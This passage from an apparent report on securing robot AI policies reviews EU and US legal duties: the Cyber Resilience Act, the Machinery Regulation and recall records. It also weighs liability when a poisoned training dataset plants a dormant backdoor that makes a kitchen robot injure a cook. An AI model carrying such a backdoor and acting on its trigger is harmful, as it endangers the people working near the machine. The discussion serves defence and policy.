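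Removing a repository from a hub prevents new downloads from that address. It doesn't delete the copies on builders' disks, inside container images or in other people's repositories, and the hub can't stop the robots that run them. People can download public models without an account, so the hub may not know whom to warn. A robot that uses a local copy and an offline policy server, otherwise good precautions, will keep running the model after its removal. A company that sells robots therefore needs its own record of the digest of the model on each robot, and a way to reach each owner.

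### Legal duties in the European Union

Two EU regulations cover most of this topic. The Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of connected hardware and software, and the Machinery Regulation governs the physical safety of machines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
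| August 2, 2028 | Deadline for new requirements on high-risk AI in machinery |

**The Cyber Resilience Act.** Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single EU platform, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

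The reporting duty extends to products sold before December 2027. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, and a customer's complaint can start the reporting deadline. A robot company therefore needs someone who can recognise that a complaint like "the arm keeps dropping things near the blue mug" may point to a security problem.

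The law is less clear about how to classify a dormant backdoor. The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Such evidence may not exist if the builder found the backdoor in a test. But the European Union's text of the act also counts an incident as severe if it *could* impair a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. A planted backdoor in a robot on sale seems to fit that description, so reporting it as an incident is safer. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

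From December 2027, manufacturers must list their products' components in a machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For a policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA, a company might meet that minimum by listing OpenVLA but not its components, which would make the list less useful in a recall.

They must also exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free ones. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they develop. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The European Commission's guidance on the act, published in July 2026, is not binding, according to Jones Day.

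The Machinery Regulation also applies to a company that builds a machine for its own use. It exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the older rules before January 20, 2027 can stay on sale.

Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and must record evidence of changes to its software or settings. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. If the robot's safety depends on the policy, the weights would seem to be safety-critical data. With a separate safety controller, the manufacturer has far fewer files to protect and justify to an inspector.

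The control system of a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must also prevent actions outside the defined task and movement space. A workspace limit keeps the robot within the movement space but doesn't stop it from doing the wrong task there. It is debatable whether a policy whose weights stay fixed after training is "self-evolving".

Under a 2026 European Union amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which sets a deadline of August 2, 2028. The amendment didn't postpone the Machinery Regulation itself, and a later Northern Ireland Assembly paper still gives its starting date as January 20, 2027.

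### The United States

The US appears to have no federal law equivalent to the Cyber Resilience Act. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) identifies ANSI/RIA R15.06 as the US adoption of ISO 10218, but the standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and companies that sell consumer products must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both duties could cover a robot that drops knives, but neither requires anyone to check where its model came from.

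### The unpaid publisher and the company that sells the robot

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a robot policy for free, not knowing that one of its training datasets was poisoned. A company fine-tunes the policy and sells it in a kitchen robot, and the backdoor causes the robot to injure a cook.

The laboratory can argue that it earned nothing, never saw the robot and had no say over whether it would hold a knife. The company chose the model, profited from the sale and could have installed safety limits. If publishers were liable for every use of their work, many would stop publishing, and builders would have fewer models to inspect and compare.

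The company can reply that it had no reliable way to find the backdoor, because nobody has shown that scanning a VLA model's weights before deployment works. The laboratory chose the training data and could have reviewed it. One precaution by a publisher also protects thousands of users, who would otherwise repeat the same checks. Some businesses also benefit from the models they release for free. NVIDIA sells the computers that run GR00T, and Physical Intelligence sells access to newer models than the ones it gives away.

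EU law mostly exempts laboratories that publish free and open-source software without monetising it. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat this as a commercial activity, so the manufacturer's duties don't apply. Hosting such software doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for it as a seller. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as maintaining a security policy, and are exempt from fines under the act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also exempts non-commercial open-source software. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets injured people claim against the manufacturer that built the software into its product.

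These exemptions may not cover every open checkpoint. The Cyber Resilience Act defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. A licence that forbids commercial use wouldn't qualify, and it is unclear what counts as the source code of a set of weights. The act also treats software as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, which could apply to companies that publish VLA models.

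Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that responsibility should lie with those who design, manufacture and deploy a technology, not with the workers who use it. That protects the cook but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the laboratory and the company.

The company deploying the robot should bear most of the responsibility, even though it couldn't have found the backdoor, because it could have kept the knife away from people. No publisher can do that for a robot it has never seen. It is still reasonable to expect publishers to sign their releases, list their training data, keep old revisions available and answer security reports. Someone who plants a backdoor on purpose has no claim to the protection meant for unpaid volunteers.
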